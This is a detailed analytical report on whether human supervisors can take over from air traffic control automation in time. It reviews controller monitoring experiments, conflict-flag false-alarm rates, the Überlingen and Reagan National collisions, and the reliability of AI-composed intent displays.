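In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) showed 20 working controllers from the Atlanta centre replays of real errors in which a colleague had let two aircraft get too close. Each controller watched three replays from airspace they were certified to work, each covering the ten minutes before the loss of separation. The screen went blank twice, two minutes before the loss and again as it happened. The controllers then had to mark every aircraft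 they remembered on an empty map and describe what it was doing.

There were 13 aircraft on average. The controllers remembered 67 per cent of them, but were often wrong about the details of those they remembered. Endsley and Rodgers compared their results with a 1991 study by Mogford and Tansley, in which trainees controlled simulated traffic themselves and answered similar questions.

| Detail recalled correctly | Qualified controllers watching replays | Trainees controlling traffic |
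|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 60% | 73% |
| Heading | 48% | 82% |
| Number in the call sign | 38% | 55% (whole call sign) |
| Speed | 28% | 53% |

The trainees did better despite having less experience, which suggests that controlling traffic helps people remember it. But the two groups saw different traffic, so the comparison is only rough.

The results on the dangerous pairs are more worrying. Endsley and Rodgers had 14 usable replays with four viewers each, or 56 viewings. Two minutes before separation was lost, viewers named the pair in 6 of the 56. They named it in 47 at the moment of the loss, when a supervisor would be too late to prevent it.

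There are reasons not to take the 6 in 56 at face value. The errors had all occurred under a working controller, and in 8 of the 12 cases with a record, that controller hadn't noticed the error either. Some of the mistaken instructions may have come in the last two minutes, in which case there was nothing to see at the first freeze. The replays were also busier than normal Atlanta traffic, which averaged about 8 aircraft. Recall dropped quickly above 8 to 10 aircraft, but accuracy about separation problems did not, so the controllers seem to have given up other details to keep track of separation.

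Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, made a fairer comparison by having the same people both control traffic and monitor it. Sixteen controllers from 12 American centres learned an invented sector and then worked four half-hour runs. They controlled the traffic in two runs and only monitored it in the other two, with an aircraft entering the sector either every two minutes or every minute. Willems and Truitt had in mind Free Flight, a 1990s proposal in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their aircraft apart while controllers monitored them.

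About every five minutes, a researcher rang the controller's landline and asked a question such as which of two aircraft was higher. The radar screen stayed on, so controllers could look up the answer, and the test measured how fast they found it. When monitoring busy traffic, they took twice as long to answer questions about the present situation as in any of the other three conditions, so they had a weaker grasp of what was on the screen. They also picked up the phone sooner than when they were controlling busy traffic, so they had time to spare.

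After each run, the controllers matched aircraft labels to positions less accurately if they had been monitoring, yet they rated their own awareness about the same in both jobs. This is good reason for caution about the high self-ratings from NASA's simulations. It also means a supervisor may not know when to start paying closer attention.

When traffic was light, however, monitoring didn't slow controllers' answers, and in no condition did they take longer to answer questions about where aircraft would be later. They also found monitoring less tiring, and their workload ratings stayed flat through the half hour instead of rising gradually.

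In an experiment published in 2001, Metzger and Parasuraman measured how quickly controllers monitoring traffic find conflicts. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a summary of their paper, reports 14 certified controllers, although the paper's abstract gives 18. Each controller worked scenarios averaging 11 or 17 aircraft. As active controllers they found and solved conflicts, and as monitors they only clicked a button when they saw one.

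Active controllers spotted conflicts an average of 251 seconds in advance, compared with 197 seconds for monitors. The difference came entirely from the heavier traffic, where monitors took 118 seconds longer. With 11 aircraft, monitors were no slower than active controllers.

In the same experiment, participants missed 65 per cent of the conflicts in the heavier traffic and 15 per cent in the lighter traffic. Controlling the traffic made them faster than monitoring it did, but didn't significantly reduce the share of conflicts they missed. The heavier traffic, at 17 aircraft, was only a little above the 15 that Erzberger thought a person could safely monitor. The traffic was harder than usual because it followed no fixed routes, which the controllers weren't used to, but the result is still awkward for people who want controllers to keep separating aircraft.

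These experiments make a fairly strong case that monitoring busy traffic slows people down, but none of the participants took over control. Endsley and Rodgers's controllers watched recordings, Willems and Truitt's answered questions about traffic in which nothing failed, and the people monitoring traffic for Metzger and Parasuraman clicked a button. The results show how ready a person is at the moment of failure, but they don't show how well that person would then recover the sector.

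### When the software is nearly always right

People also check a system less when it has rarely failed. Researchers call this complacency, but it is close to reasonable. If the software sends one bad instruction in 10,000 and a proper check takes 10 seconds, the supervisor has to spend about 28 hours checking for each fault caught. At one instruction a minute, a bad one comes along about once in 167 hours on duty. Skipping any one check almost certainly does no harm, so asking people to be more vigilant is unlikely to change much.

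Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less work. When it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without the aid than with it. One conflict in one experiment isn't enough to estimate a rate. It does suggest that people with an aid stop looking for some of what they would otherwise find, and a supervisor has to keep looking to catch silent failures.

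Short experiments may make this problem look smaller than it is. Willems and Truitt's runs lasted 30 minutes. In the earlier research they reviewed on radar and sonar monitoring, attention usually declined only after a long time, such as two hours, though some researchers had found a decline much sooner.

The broadest evidence comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but it left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the system failed. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

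That boundary is close to the one the National Research Council drew in 1998, and the agreement between a panel's judgement and a later statistical analysis is some evidence for it. The meta-analysis supports the claim that a supervisor will do worse after a failure than someone who was doing the work. But because it averages across many kinds of task, it can't show whether the difference is ten seconds or two minutes.

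Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so designers should build up principles from studies of real complex work. This is a serious objection to applying a number from the meta-analysis to a control room, but it casts less doubt on the general direction of the result, because qualified controllers in air traffic simulations showed the same loss of awareness. The objection also does little to support the case for supervision, because if complex systems are that unpredictable, nobody can assume that recovery will go well.

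### Signallers and automatic route setting

Railways employ people to supervise automated traffic, which air traffic control does not yet do. Since the late 1980s, British signalling centres have used Automatic Route Setting, which uses the timetable to set a route for each approaching train and determines which goes first when two need the same track. The signaller monitors the system and can intervene.

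Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Understanding is key*, observed experienced signallers in four centres for 90 minutes, sorted their activity into five categories and compared this with their answers to a questionnaire about trust. Signallers at very similar workstations behaved quite differently. Some intervened often, while others let the system run and spent more time on things other than signalling. The strongest factor in these signallers' trust was how well they understood the automation, whereas laboratory studies usually find that trust depends mainly on how reliable the automation is.

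If two people with the same screen and the same trains can differ so much in how involved they are, an average takeover time doesn't show the cases that a safety assessment should cover. A provider would have to plan for a supervisor who has left the software alone for an hour.

Some signallers became reluctant to work with the automation, and even switched it off, when they couldn't follow what it was about to do or had too little time to change it. A supervisor with 40 aircraft can't switch the automation off and carry on by hand, as a signaller can.

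Some railway evidence also favours automation. In *Impact of automation*, Balfe and colleagues simulated three arrangements: software set routes from the timetable, trains followed paths chosen in advance, or the signaller moved every train. Signallers reported less workload as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted running, and their performance varied least at the highest level. So a supervisor can cope with disrupted traffic while the automation still works, but coping with the loss of the automation is a different task.

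A slow takeover is also much less dangerous on a railway. Trains can stop, and a separate safety system called the interlocking prevents both people and software from setting conflicting routes. If a signaller takes five minutes to understand a failure, passengers are delayed. The railway has in effect adopted the fourth view, in which people supervise for efficiency and an independent layer provides safety. We can learn a lot from railways about how people behave as supervisors, but little about whether they could take over in time to prevent a collision between two aircraft.

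### A hundred seconds

Suppose BAW123 and AEU666 are flying straight at each other at the same level, each at 450 knots. They close at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. The software flags the conflict when they are 30 miles apart and does nothing more. The gap shrinks by 25 miles in the next 100 seconds, and after that they lose 5-mile separation.

The supervisor can't use all of this time, because the aircraft needs some of it to get out of the way. If one aircraft could turn instantly through an angle *θ* when the two were *D* miles apart, they would pass *D* × sin(*θ*/2) miles from each other. A 30-degree turn would therefore have to happen at least 19 miles out. Real aircraft have to start sooner because they turn gradually. A jet at this speed, banking at 25 degrees, turns about 1.1 degrees a second.

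| Escape manoeuvre | Latest start after the flag |
|---|---|
| One aircraft turns 30 degrees | 29 seconds |
| One aircraft turns 60 degrees | 53 seconds |
| Both aircraft turn right 30 degrees | 66 seconds |
| One aircraft descends 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute | 70 seconds |

Before any of these can start, the supervisor has to notice the flag, rebuild a mental picture of the traffic around the two aircraft, decide what to do, and give an instruction, which the pilot has to read back and act on. There is little evidence on how long this takes, so the figures below are assumptions, two of them guided by a source.

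| Step | Controller already working the traffic | Supervisor who was watching | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the flag and take it in | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | Controllers who reviewed the CODA assistant wanted 10 or 15 seconds to veto a proposal |
| Rebuild the picture | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | Answers took twice as long in Willems and Truitt's busy monitoring runs |
| Decide | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | Assumed |
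| Give the instruction | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | Assumed |
| Readback and start of the manoeuvre | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | Assumed |
| Total | 40 seconds | 50 seconds | |

On these numbers, neither the working controller nor the supervisor has time to use the gentle turn. The controller can turn one aircraft by 60 degrees with 13 seconds to spare, and the supervisor can do so with 3, which is not enough if the pilot asks for the instruction again. A descent leaves the supervisor 20 seconds to spare, provided the level below is free, and in a crowded sector someone has to check that.

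Adding up the steps probably overestimates the total time for a skilled person. De Rooij tried to map how controllers detect and resolve conflicts as a sequence of mental steps, but found the steps hard to quantify because experts take shortcuts and do several things at once. However, the table leaves out interruptions, a second alarm and any moment of disbelief, all of which would add time.

The supervisor would have to use the radio, because a data link exchange can take up to two minutes and could use up all 100 seconds. The aircraft would meet 120 seconds after the flag, and TCAS, the backup, acts when a collision may be about 45 seconds away, so it could step in after about 75 seconds. As long as both transponders worked, a failed takeover would be more likely to end in a loss of separation than in a collision. But a late instruction from the supervisor would reach the pilots just as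 TCAS was giving them different guidance.

If the flag comes earlier, 8 minutes before the loss of separation, the aircraft are 125 miles apart and the supervisor has 480 seconds for a 50-second job. The ten seconds that monitoring adds hardly matter. A supervisor can very probably take over in time when the software flags a single conflict this early, and critics of supervision by exception should concede this.

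A failure is likely to affect more than one conflict, though. NASA's busier runs in 2010 produced nearly one conflict per sector per minute. If the software stopped solving them and each took the supervisor 50 seconds, solving conflicts alone would take 47 seconds of every minute. At 70 seconds each, they would take 66 seconds of work per minute, and the supervisor would fall further behind however early the flags came.

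A failure with no flag is worse still. In heavy traffic, Metzger and Parasuraman's monitors took 118 seconds longer than active controllers to find a conflict by eye, and that extra delay alone exceeds the whole budget. In some of their other results, monitors gave 197 seconds' warning on average, which is enough for a takeover, so the problem is the conflicts they saw late or missed.

### Deciding whether to step in

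The table allows five seconds for a decision, which assumes that the supervisor knows one is needed. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, describe an experiment that casts doubt on that assumption. They taught controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers the rules of a future system in which aircraft would mostly separate themselves, then had them work together through incidents that could happen under those rules. The incidents in this series of studies included a communications failure, a thunderstorm front and a loss of cabin pressure.

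Stepping in early appealed to the controllers, but it was hard to justify when the aircraft might still resolve the problem themselves, and it reduced traffic flow and added to the controllers' own work. If they waited, they had to take over while the situation was getting worse. In the 10 seconds a controller spends waiting for better evidence, two aircraft closing at 900 knots get 2.5 nautical miles nearer to each other.

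Dekker and Woods also recall a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants. Supervisors couldn't see clearly what the control system was doing or be sure how their own actions would combine with its automatic corrections, so they often left problems to grow. An air traffic supervisor has the same reason to hesitate, because the software may be about to move one of the aircraft, and two corrections can recreate the conflict.

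Procedures could help. If a flag always meant that the software had stopped acting on those two aircraft, the supervisor wouldn't have to guess whether it had. Dekker and Woods's participants were supervising pilots, who had their own intentions, but software could follow a stricter rule. This only works for failures that the software recognises.

### Are the experiments too old or too small?

Supporters of supervision can fairly object that the controller experiments were small, with between 14 and 20 participants. But in the comparisons by Willems and Truitt and by Metzger and Parasuraman, each person did both jobs, which makes a small sample more informative. The two teams also used quite different tests, and both found that monitoring does little harm in light traffic and much more in busy traffic. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its exact size is too uncertain to design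 a control room around the 118-second figure.

A better objection is that the equipment in these studies is old. Willems and Truitt's controllers had a rack of paper flight strips, and the Atlanta replays date from 1993 and 1994. Displays like those at Maastricht, which mark conflict-free headings and levels, should help a supervisor build a mental picture of the traffic and decide faster. They might remove much of the difference between a supervisor and a working controller. But a display that uses the same predictions as the failed software may be wrong at the same time, so a provider would need to know which displays remain reliable during which failures.

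Practice might also help. Metzger and Parasuraman thought that controllers with more experience of unstructured airspace might suffer less from monitoring it. But years of supervision could weaken the skills they need to take over.

Critics sometimes complain, correctly, that experimenters make failures too common, but this probably makes takeovers faster in the laboratory than in real operations. Endsley and Rodgers warned their participants that the screen would freeze, though not when, and people in a conflict-detection experiment know there will be conflicts to detect. A supervisor at four in the morning, after months without a fault, has no such warning.

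The most promising response is to design the job so that people stay involved. Willems and Truitt, drawing on the researcher David Hopkin, suggest giving monitors an extra task that keeps them in touch with the traffic. They also cite a series of experiments in which removing the work of handling flight strips did not harm controllers' thinking and sometimes improved it, in contrast to the strip study that the National Research Council's 1998 panel cited. Perhaps writing on strips is useful only when it makes the controller think about the aircraft. If so, an extra task would keep monitors ready only if it involved real choices about the traffic.

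Shared control meets that condition because the controller makes real choices about some of the flights. But the software never failed in de Rooij's experiments, so they couldn't show how quickly controllers would take over flights they had been watching less closely. The CODA simulation didn't test a takeover either, though both it and de Rooij's experiments, reported in 2025, used better displays and more capable software than the studies of the 1990s.

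### A trial that would settle it

The research still lacks an experiment in which the software fails while a person is supervising it, to test whether the aircraft stay apart. It would need licensed controllers, current displays, and software that had worked well long enough for the controllers to trust it, probably over weeks of shifts. Each participant should face only one failure, without warning, because afterwards they will be looking for the next one and their results will be less representative of real service.

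Half the failures should be flagged and half not, because the time budget suggests that these are almost different problems. The researchers would also need to vary the traffic, from the 15 aircraft a person can handle up to the number the provider hopes to reach, and to compare consent, exception and shared control. The main measure should be whether separation held until the traffic had thinned to a manageable level. Reaction times and awareness scores would help explain that result but can't replace it.

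Earlier work provides some of the groundwork. In 1998 the National Research Council recommended models of recovery in dense traffic and a simulation facility for studying how people respond to rare, unexpected events. In a series of smaller NASA studies, Mercer, Homola and colleagues have varied the traffic, the length of the run and whether controllers who had to resolve conflicts also helped detect them.

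Testing whether supervisors can take over in time requires many participants. If 90 per cent of working controllers kept aircraft apart after a failure and only 70 per cent of supervisors did, researchers would need about 62 people in each group, several times as many as in earlier experiments, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even that large a difference. Proving that takeover is safe would require more people still. If 300 supervisors in a row recovered successfully, that would support a failure rate below about one in 100, and only for the kinds of failure tested.

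Few providers could release that many controllers for weeks, but several could hide the same failures in simulator sessions their controllers already attend and pool the results. People expect trouble in a simulator, so supervisors would do somewhat better there than on the job, which makes a bad result more convincing than a good one. If they still lost separation with 30 aircraft and a clear flag, a provider could not count on them to take over at that level of traffic. If they succeeded with eight minutes' warning but not with two, the provider could keep a human backup for failures that reliably give eight minutes, but would need an independent system for the rest.

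## Can exception flags carry the supervisor's attention?

A takeover usually begins when the supervisor notices a flag. Nobody can watch 40 aircraft closely, so under supervision by exception, the flags largely determine which ones the supervisor looks at. This works only if dangerous cases raise flags and the supervisor still takes flags seriously after seeing many harmless ones.

### What raises a flag, and what doesn't

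Software raises a flag when two things that should match don't, or when a measurement crosses a limit. In the examples below, BAW123 is cleared to 33,000 feet and AEU666 is crossing at 34,000.

| Type of flag | What triggers it | Example | When the software stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted conflict | Two forecast paths come too close | AEU666 is about to descend through BAW123's level | The forecast leaves out a local rule or a pilot's request |
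| Deviation from clearance or plan | The radar track doesn't match the stored instruction | BAW123 climbs through 33,000 feet | The stored instruction is wrong and the aircraft follows it |
| Low confidence | The software's estimate of its own error exceeds a set level | Uncertain winds make AEU666's descent hard to predict | The forecast is wrong but the error estimate is small |
| Design limit reached | Conditions leave the range that the makers tested | Storms block every route the software can use | Nobody listed the condition as a limit |
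| System fault | A component fails a check | The data link stops confirming messages | The fault also disables the check |

Some of these flags already exist. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes a control system for West African upper airspace that has more than 11 alarms, including monitors that check each aircraft against its route and cleared level. The yellow box in NASA's 2012 simulation marked a design limit, and a drone's Nonconforming state flags a deviation.

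A predicted conflict or deviation usually involves one or two aircraft, but a design limit or system fault can affect the whole sector. One flag for either of the latter may create far more work than a dozen for predicted conflicts.

Overlapping checks catch some of the errors in the right-hand column. If someone stores 34,000 feet as BAW123's cleared level by mistake and the aircraft climbs to it, the deviation check raises no flag, but the conflict forecast shows AEU666 in the way. An altimeter error can defeat both checks. If AEU666's altimeter reads 34,000 feet when the aircraft is really at 33,000, and the transponder sends out the same reading, every check shows 1,000 feet between AEU666 and another aircraft at 33,000 feet. Better tuning can't make the software flag this error, because its data contain no evidence of a problem.

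### Early warning against false alarms

Where the software does have evidence, its makers must choose how much is enough to raise a flag. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes the same choice for collision warnings in cars. Earlier warnings give drivers more time to avoid a crash, but more of them are unnecessary, which makes drivers trust the system less.

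Earlier flags give more warning, but a smaller share of them are real conflicts. Suppose two aircraft are at the same level, and the forecast of how far apart they will pass has a standard error of 0.8 nautical miles two minutes ahead and 4 miles ten minutes ahead. To flag about 98 per cent of the pairs that will pass at exactly 5 miles, the software needs a margin of twice that error. It therefore has to flag every pair with a predicted distance under 6.6 miles two minutes ahead, or under 13 miles ten minutes ahead. If passing distances are evenly spread, about 76 per cent of the flags raised two minutes ahead are real conflicts, compared with 38 per cent of those raised ten minutes ahead.

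This is why Erzberger's program waits until 8 minutes remain. A supervisor who is slower to take over might need earlier flags, which would raise the false alarm rate.

### Ten conflicts in 10,000 pairs

Real conflicts are also rare among the aircraft pairs that the software has to check, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false flags. Suppose the software checks 10,000 pairs a day, and 10 of them would lose separation if nobody acted. A detector that catches 99 per cent of real conflicts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other pairs would flag an average of 9.9 real conflicts and about 100 harmless pairs a day, so only 9 per cent of its flags would be real.

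If the false alarm rate is cut to 0.1 per cent, about half the flags are real. The two ways to cut it have quite different effects on safety.

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1%, from a better detector | 0.1%, from a stricter threshold on the first detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflicts flagged per day | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| False flags per day | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are real | 9% | About half | About half |
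| Real conflicts with no flag | 1 in 10 days | 1 in 10 days | 6 in 10 days |

The last column assumes that the detector's scores for real conflicts and for harmless pairs follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a provider that raises the threshold in response to complaints about false alarms would miss six times as many conflicts. Better forecasts avoid that increase but still leave about one conflict every ten days unflagged. For nine flags in ten to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 9,000.

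Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) that although radars and detection programs had become accurate, car collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms would come before a real one. In air traffic, system faults are probably rarer than conflicts, so a fault detector needs a lower false alarm rate than a conflict detector to be equally believable.

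The main problem is that supervisors may check flags less carefully after seeing ten harmless ones for each real one. The number of flags matters less, because even 110 a day is only one every 13 minutes, which a supervisor could easily check.

### Do people stop responding?

Researchers distinguish two habits that a good alarm should encourage. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means getting on with other work when it doesn't. One might expect false alarms to damage only compliance and missed events to damage only reliance.

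Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance. In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to report when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half the trials. One group had no help, and the other three had a voice alert. The alert was perfect for one group, gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials for another, and missed 32 of the 40 real failures for the third.

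Students with no alert took 0.8 seconds to report a failure. The perfect alert cut this to 0.4 seconds, and the alert that missed failures made little difference, at 0.9. With the alert that gave false alarms, students took 1.9 seconds and detected failures less accurately than with no alert. They were slow even when the alert was right, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target worse while the alert was silent, which suggests they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to. In an eye-tracking experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*), frequent false alarms also drew pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

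In the false-alarm group, 40 of the 72 alerts (56 per cent) were real. That share is slightly higher than the improved detector's in the table above, and the students would still have done better without the alerts. But these were students in short trials who knew which kind of error to expect, and a one-second delay would hardly matter eight minutes before a conflict. The experiment is better evidence of how false alarms change people's habits than of how much time a supervisor would lose.

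Records from working control rooms are more reassuring. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities and found that 47 per cent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true alerts and no more likely to fail to respond, so the study found no evidence of a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alerts lead controllers to disregard true ones. Those facilities didn't have more losses of separation either.

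The same study suggests that this is because controllers had often already seen the conflict and changed the aircraft's path before the alert came on. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) had earlier reported the same pattern in 607 alerts from 22 facilities. When controllers acted, they did so before the alert 67 per cent of the time.

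This habit also explains why estimates of nuisance alerts vary so much. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) puts the share at 62 per cent of en-route conflict alerts and 44 per cent of those nearer airports. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026), the US accident investigators' final report on the collision near Reagan National Airport, gives 81 to 87 per cent. The higher range seems to include alerts about conflicts that controllers were already solving. Adding 67 per cent of the remaining alerts to the 2008 figures gives almost exactly the NTSB's range.

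The absence of a cry-wolf effect among controllers at the five facilities is only weak evidence that supervisors would escape it. A working controller usually knows about the conflict already and can recognise a false alert at a glance, whereas a supervisor would often learn of the conflict from the flag, which is closer to the students' position.

Some alerts are false so often that people have little reason to respond. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* reports that experts reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts from an 11-month period in West African airspace and judged 313 of them false. Controllers there used other, accurate alarms to anticipate conflicts. A supervisor relying only on the short-term alerts would have seen a real one about every five and a half months.

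### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One controller at the Zurich centre was working two positions while technicians modified the centre's systems. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), traces what happened to three alerts.

The most useful flag, Zurich's visual conflict alert, never appeared. It would have come up on both of the controller's screens about two and a half minutes before the collision, almost two minutes before he began telling the Tupolev to descend. The technicians' work had put the radar display into a fallback mode without this alert. The controller knew that the mode required wider spacing between aircraft, but he didn't know that the alert was off, and the screen displayed no warning.

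The acoustic alert did sound, 32 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 6.5 nautical miles apart, but nobody in the control room heard it. It sounded only once, and nobody had to acknowledge it. The BFU doubted that it could have helped by then. The controller had already told the Tupolev to descend, and he couldn't have known that the Boeing was descending too, on the advice of its collision avoidance system, until his screen updated 12 seconds later.

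The third alert appeared at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre, whose rules required it to coordinate with Zurich before doing anything about Zurich's traffic. Controllers there saw the alert about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. Zurich's direct lines were off for most of that time because of the same technical work, and when they came back, nobody answered.

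The accident is mainly a case of a system fault that raised no flag, and false alarms played no evident part in it. A failed alert looks the same as safe traffic to a controller who believes the alert is on.

### Reagan National, 2025

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet landing at Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. This time the alert had worked and the controller had responded.

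The tower's conflict alert came on 26 seconds before the collision, while the controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. About 6 seconds after the alert began, he asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight. Three seconds later he told them to pass behind it, but someone in the Army helicopter pressed the microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words. The crew reported an aircraft in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed.

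The alert did little to help him judge the danger. Three calculations can trigger it. Some predict where the aircraft are going and others use only their current positions, but the sound and the flashing "CA" are the same for all three. Controllers told the NTSB that they often got alerts for aircraft that were already moving apart, and that an alert could continue after they had dealt with the problem. In the half hour before the collision, the alert was audible behind 18 radio transmissions from the tower. Many of these transmissions probably picked up an alert that was still sounding from before, because recordings of the last 18 minutes show only five separate alerts.

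The NTSB concluded that clearer signs of severity would reduce the mental effort of interpreting alerts and probably speed up reactions to the most critical ones. It recommended that the FAA add them and then train controllers to use them.

The controller responded in 6 seconds, so there was little room to improve his speed and more to improve what he said. He asked a question, whereas the FAA's standard wording for a serious conflict tells the pilot which way to turn and ends with "immediately". A more urgent alert might have prompted that kind of instruction, though nobody can know. He also had some reason to think that the helicopter crew was dealing with the conflict, because he had approved their earlier request to keep clear of the jet by eye. Supervisors of automation have the same reason to hesitate when they think the system is dealing with a conflict.

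### Designing better flags

Grading flags by urgency is the remedy with the most official support. In the base-rate example, using both thresholds in the first detector would produce about 19 urgent flags a day, half of them real, and 90 minor ones. The urgent flags would include 95 per cent of the conflicts the detector catches. But the minor flags would still include a real conflict about every two days, among some 180 harmless pairs, and a supervisor would quickly learn to ignore minor flags. Software would have to keep checking the pairs with minor flags and upgrade a flag when the forecast became clearer.

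Grading alerts has less experimental support. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task while an alert helped them monitor nearby traffic. Three levels of alert worked no better than two. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less, but their tracking improved, the opposite of what happened to Dixon's students. So people may tolerate frequent false alerts when they can safely give them less attention. Two levels seem a sensible starting point, and there is little evidence for a finer scale.

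Giving a reason with each flag should shorten the check that slowed Dixon's students. "AEU666 descending late, predicted 3 miles from BAW123 in 7 minutes" shows the supervisor where to look, unlike a flashing pair of letters. This idea has some indirect support, because the signallers Balfe and colleagues studied trusted automation more when they understood it. However, none of the alarm experiments tested giving reasons, and a reason based on the same faulty data as the flag could make a false alarm more convincing.

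Grouping would help most when one cause affects many aircraft. If the data link fails with 40 aircraft in the sector, one flag for the data link failure is far more useful than 40 flags for missing replies. Dixon and colleagues suspected that the number of interruptions was one reason false alarms did so much harm, and grouping would reduce that number. There is no further evidence that grouping helps. It could also hide a separate problem. If a storm pushes twelve aircraft off their routes and a thirteenth strays because its crew misheard an instruction, a single "weather deviations" flag could hide the one that needs a call.

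The acoustic alert at Überlingen is the best argument for requiring acknowledgement. A flag could repeat until someone presses a key, and go to a second person if nobody responds within, say, 10 seconds. This would show whether anyone had noticed the flag, but not whether they had understood it. Acknowledgement wouldn't have changed much at Reagan National, where the controller did notice the alert, and at Überlingen it would have come very late. A permanent indicator that the visual alert was working, with a loud warning when it stopped, might have helped more. It would take almost none of the supervisor's attention and would flag at least one kind of failure that otherwise gives no warning.

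The supervisor can't reliably find the conflicts that no flag covers by checking unflagged traffic now and then. In the base-rate example, only one unflagged pair in about 99,000 is a real conflict, so at 10 seconds a pair the supervisor would need about 275 hours to find each one. Regular checks may still be worthwhile for keeping the supervisor familiar with the traffic, and they could concentrate on the kinds of case that software handles badly, such as recent radio requests.

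A second program might catch an automated tool's errors when the supervisor misses them. The European AISA project, led by the University of Zagreb, built a system that monitors other automated tools by reasoning over a network of linked facts about the traffic. If a tool reports a conflict between two aircraft, for example, the system can check whether that is plausible. In simulations it reacted to wrong outputs that controllers sometimes missed, according to CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*. But controllers disliked its recorded voice messages because they expect only pilots to talk to them, and some thought the messages came too early.

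Adding a second detector that was as good as the first and failed independently would reduce missed conflicts from one every ten days to about one every 1,000 days. It would also nearly double the number of false flags, so the share of flags that were real would fall from 9 to 5 per cent. As with backup layers, the detectors would fail independently only if they didn't share a weak point, such as the altitude reports.

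### The records that would settle it

The quality of the flags and how people respond to them both need measuring in real traffic. Providers could start measuring quality now by running the software silently alongside working controllers and recording every flag it would have raised. But controllers usually solve a conflict before it develops, so for each instruction they give, analysts would have to simulate where the aircraft would have gone without it and check whether separation would have failed. They would also need to search the radar recordings for unflagged conflicts, using a different program from the one on trial.

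Measuring the miss rate this way wouldn't take very long. At 10 real conflicts a day, a month would provide 300. If the detector missed 1 per cent of them, about three would have no flag, and the analysts could conclude only that the miss rate was between about 0.2 and 3 per cent. A year would narrow the range to 0.7 to 1.4 per cent. Faults and design limits come up too rarely for this method, but providers could add them to simulator tests of takeover, for instance by switching off an alert and seeing whether anyone notices.

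Supervisors' responses to flags are harder to study before trials of supervision begin. Once the trials start, the provider should log when each flag appeared, when the supervisor first looked at it, what they did and whether the conflict was real. It should also vary the threshold between otherwise similar sectors, because comparing five facilities with different traffic and habits can't isolate the effect of false alarms. If supervisors responded to real flags just as promptly when 9 per cent of flags were real as when half were, the provider could set a low threshold and accept the extra flags. If they responded more slowly or less carefully when fewer flags were real, the provider would need better forecasts before it let flags direct their attention, because a stricter threshold would only replace conflicts that supervisors ignored with conflicts that were never flagged.

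## Can AI-generated intent displays give a true picture?

A flag points the supervisor to a pair of aircraft. To decide what to do about them, the supervisor needs to know what each one will do next, which an intent display is meant to show. Controllers have always had something like this, even if it was only a route on a paper strip. Newer displays show AI-synthesised intent, a statement that a model infers or composes from several sources instead of passing on what a pilot or system declared.

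A line such as "BAW123 climbing to 33,000 feet, will pass below AEU666" takes a couple of seconds to read, but it could come from the airline's paperwork, the aircraft's computer, a guess based on radar or the automation's own plans. These sources go wrong in different ways.

### Five things called intent

| Kind of intent | Source | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filed plan | The airline, before departure | A controller has since changed the route or level |
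| Trajectory sent down by the aircraft | The onboard flight computer, by data link | The crew has entered the wrong data, or is flying a heading or level that the computer's plan doesn't include |
| Inference from movement | A model that projects the radar track | The track shows a turn only after it has begun, and a short detour can look like a new course |
| The automation's own plan | The program that chooses the instructions | The program replans, the pilot can't comply, or the input data are wrong |
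| Text composed by a language model | Any of the above, rewritten as prose | The model drops a condition, confuses two flights or adds a detail that no source contains |

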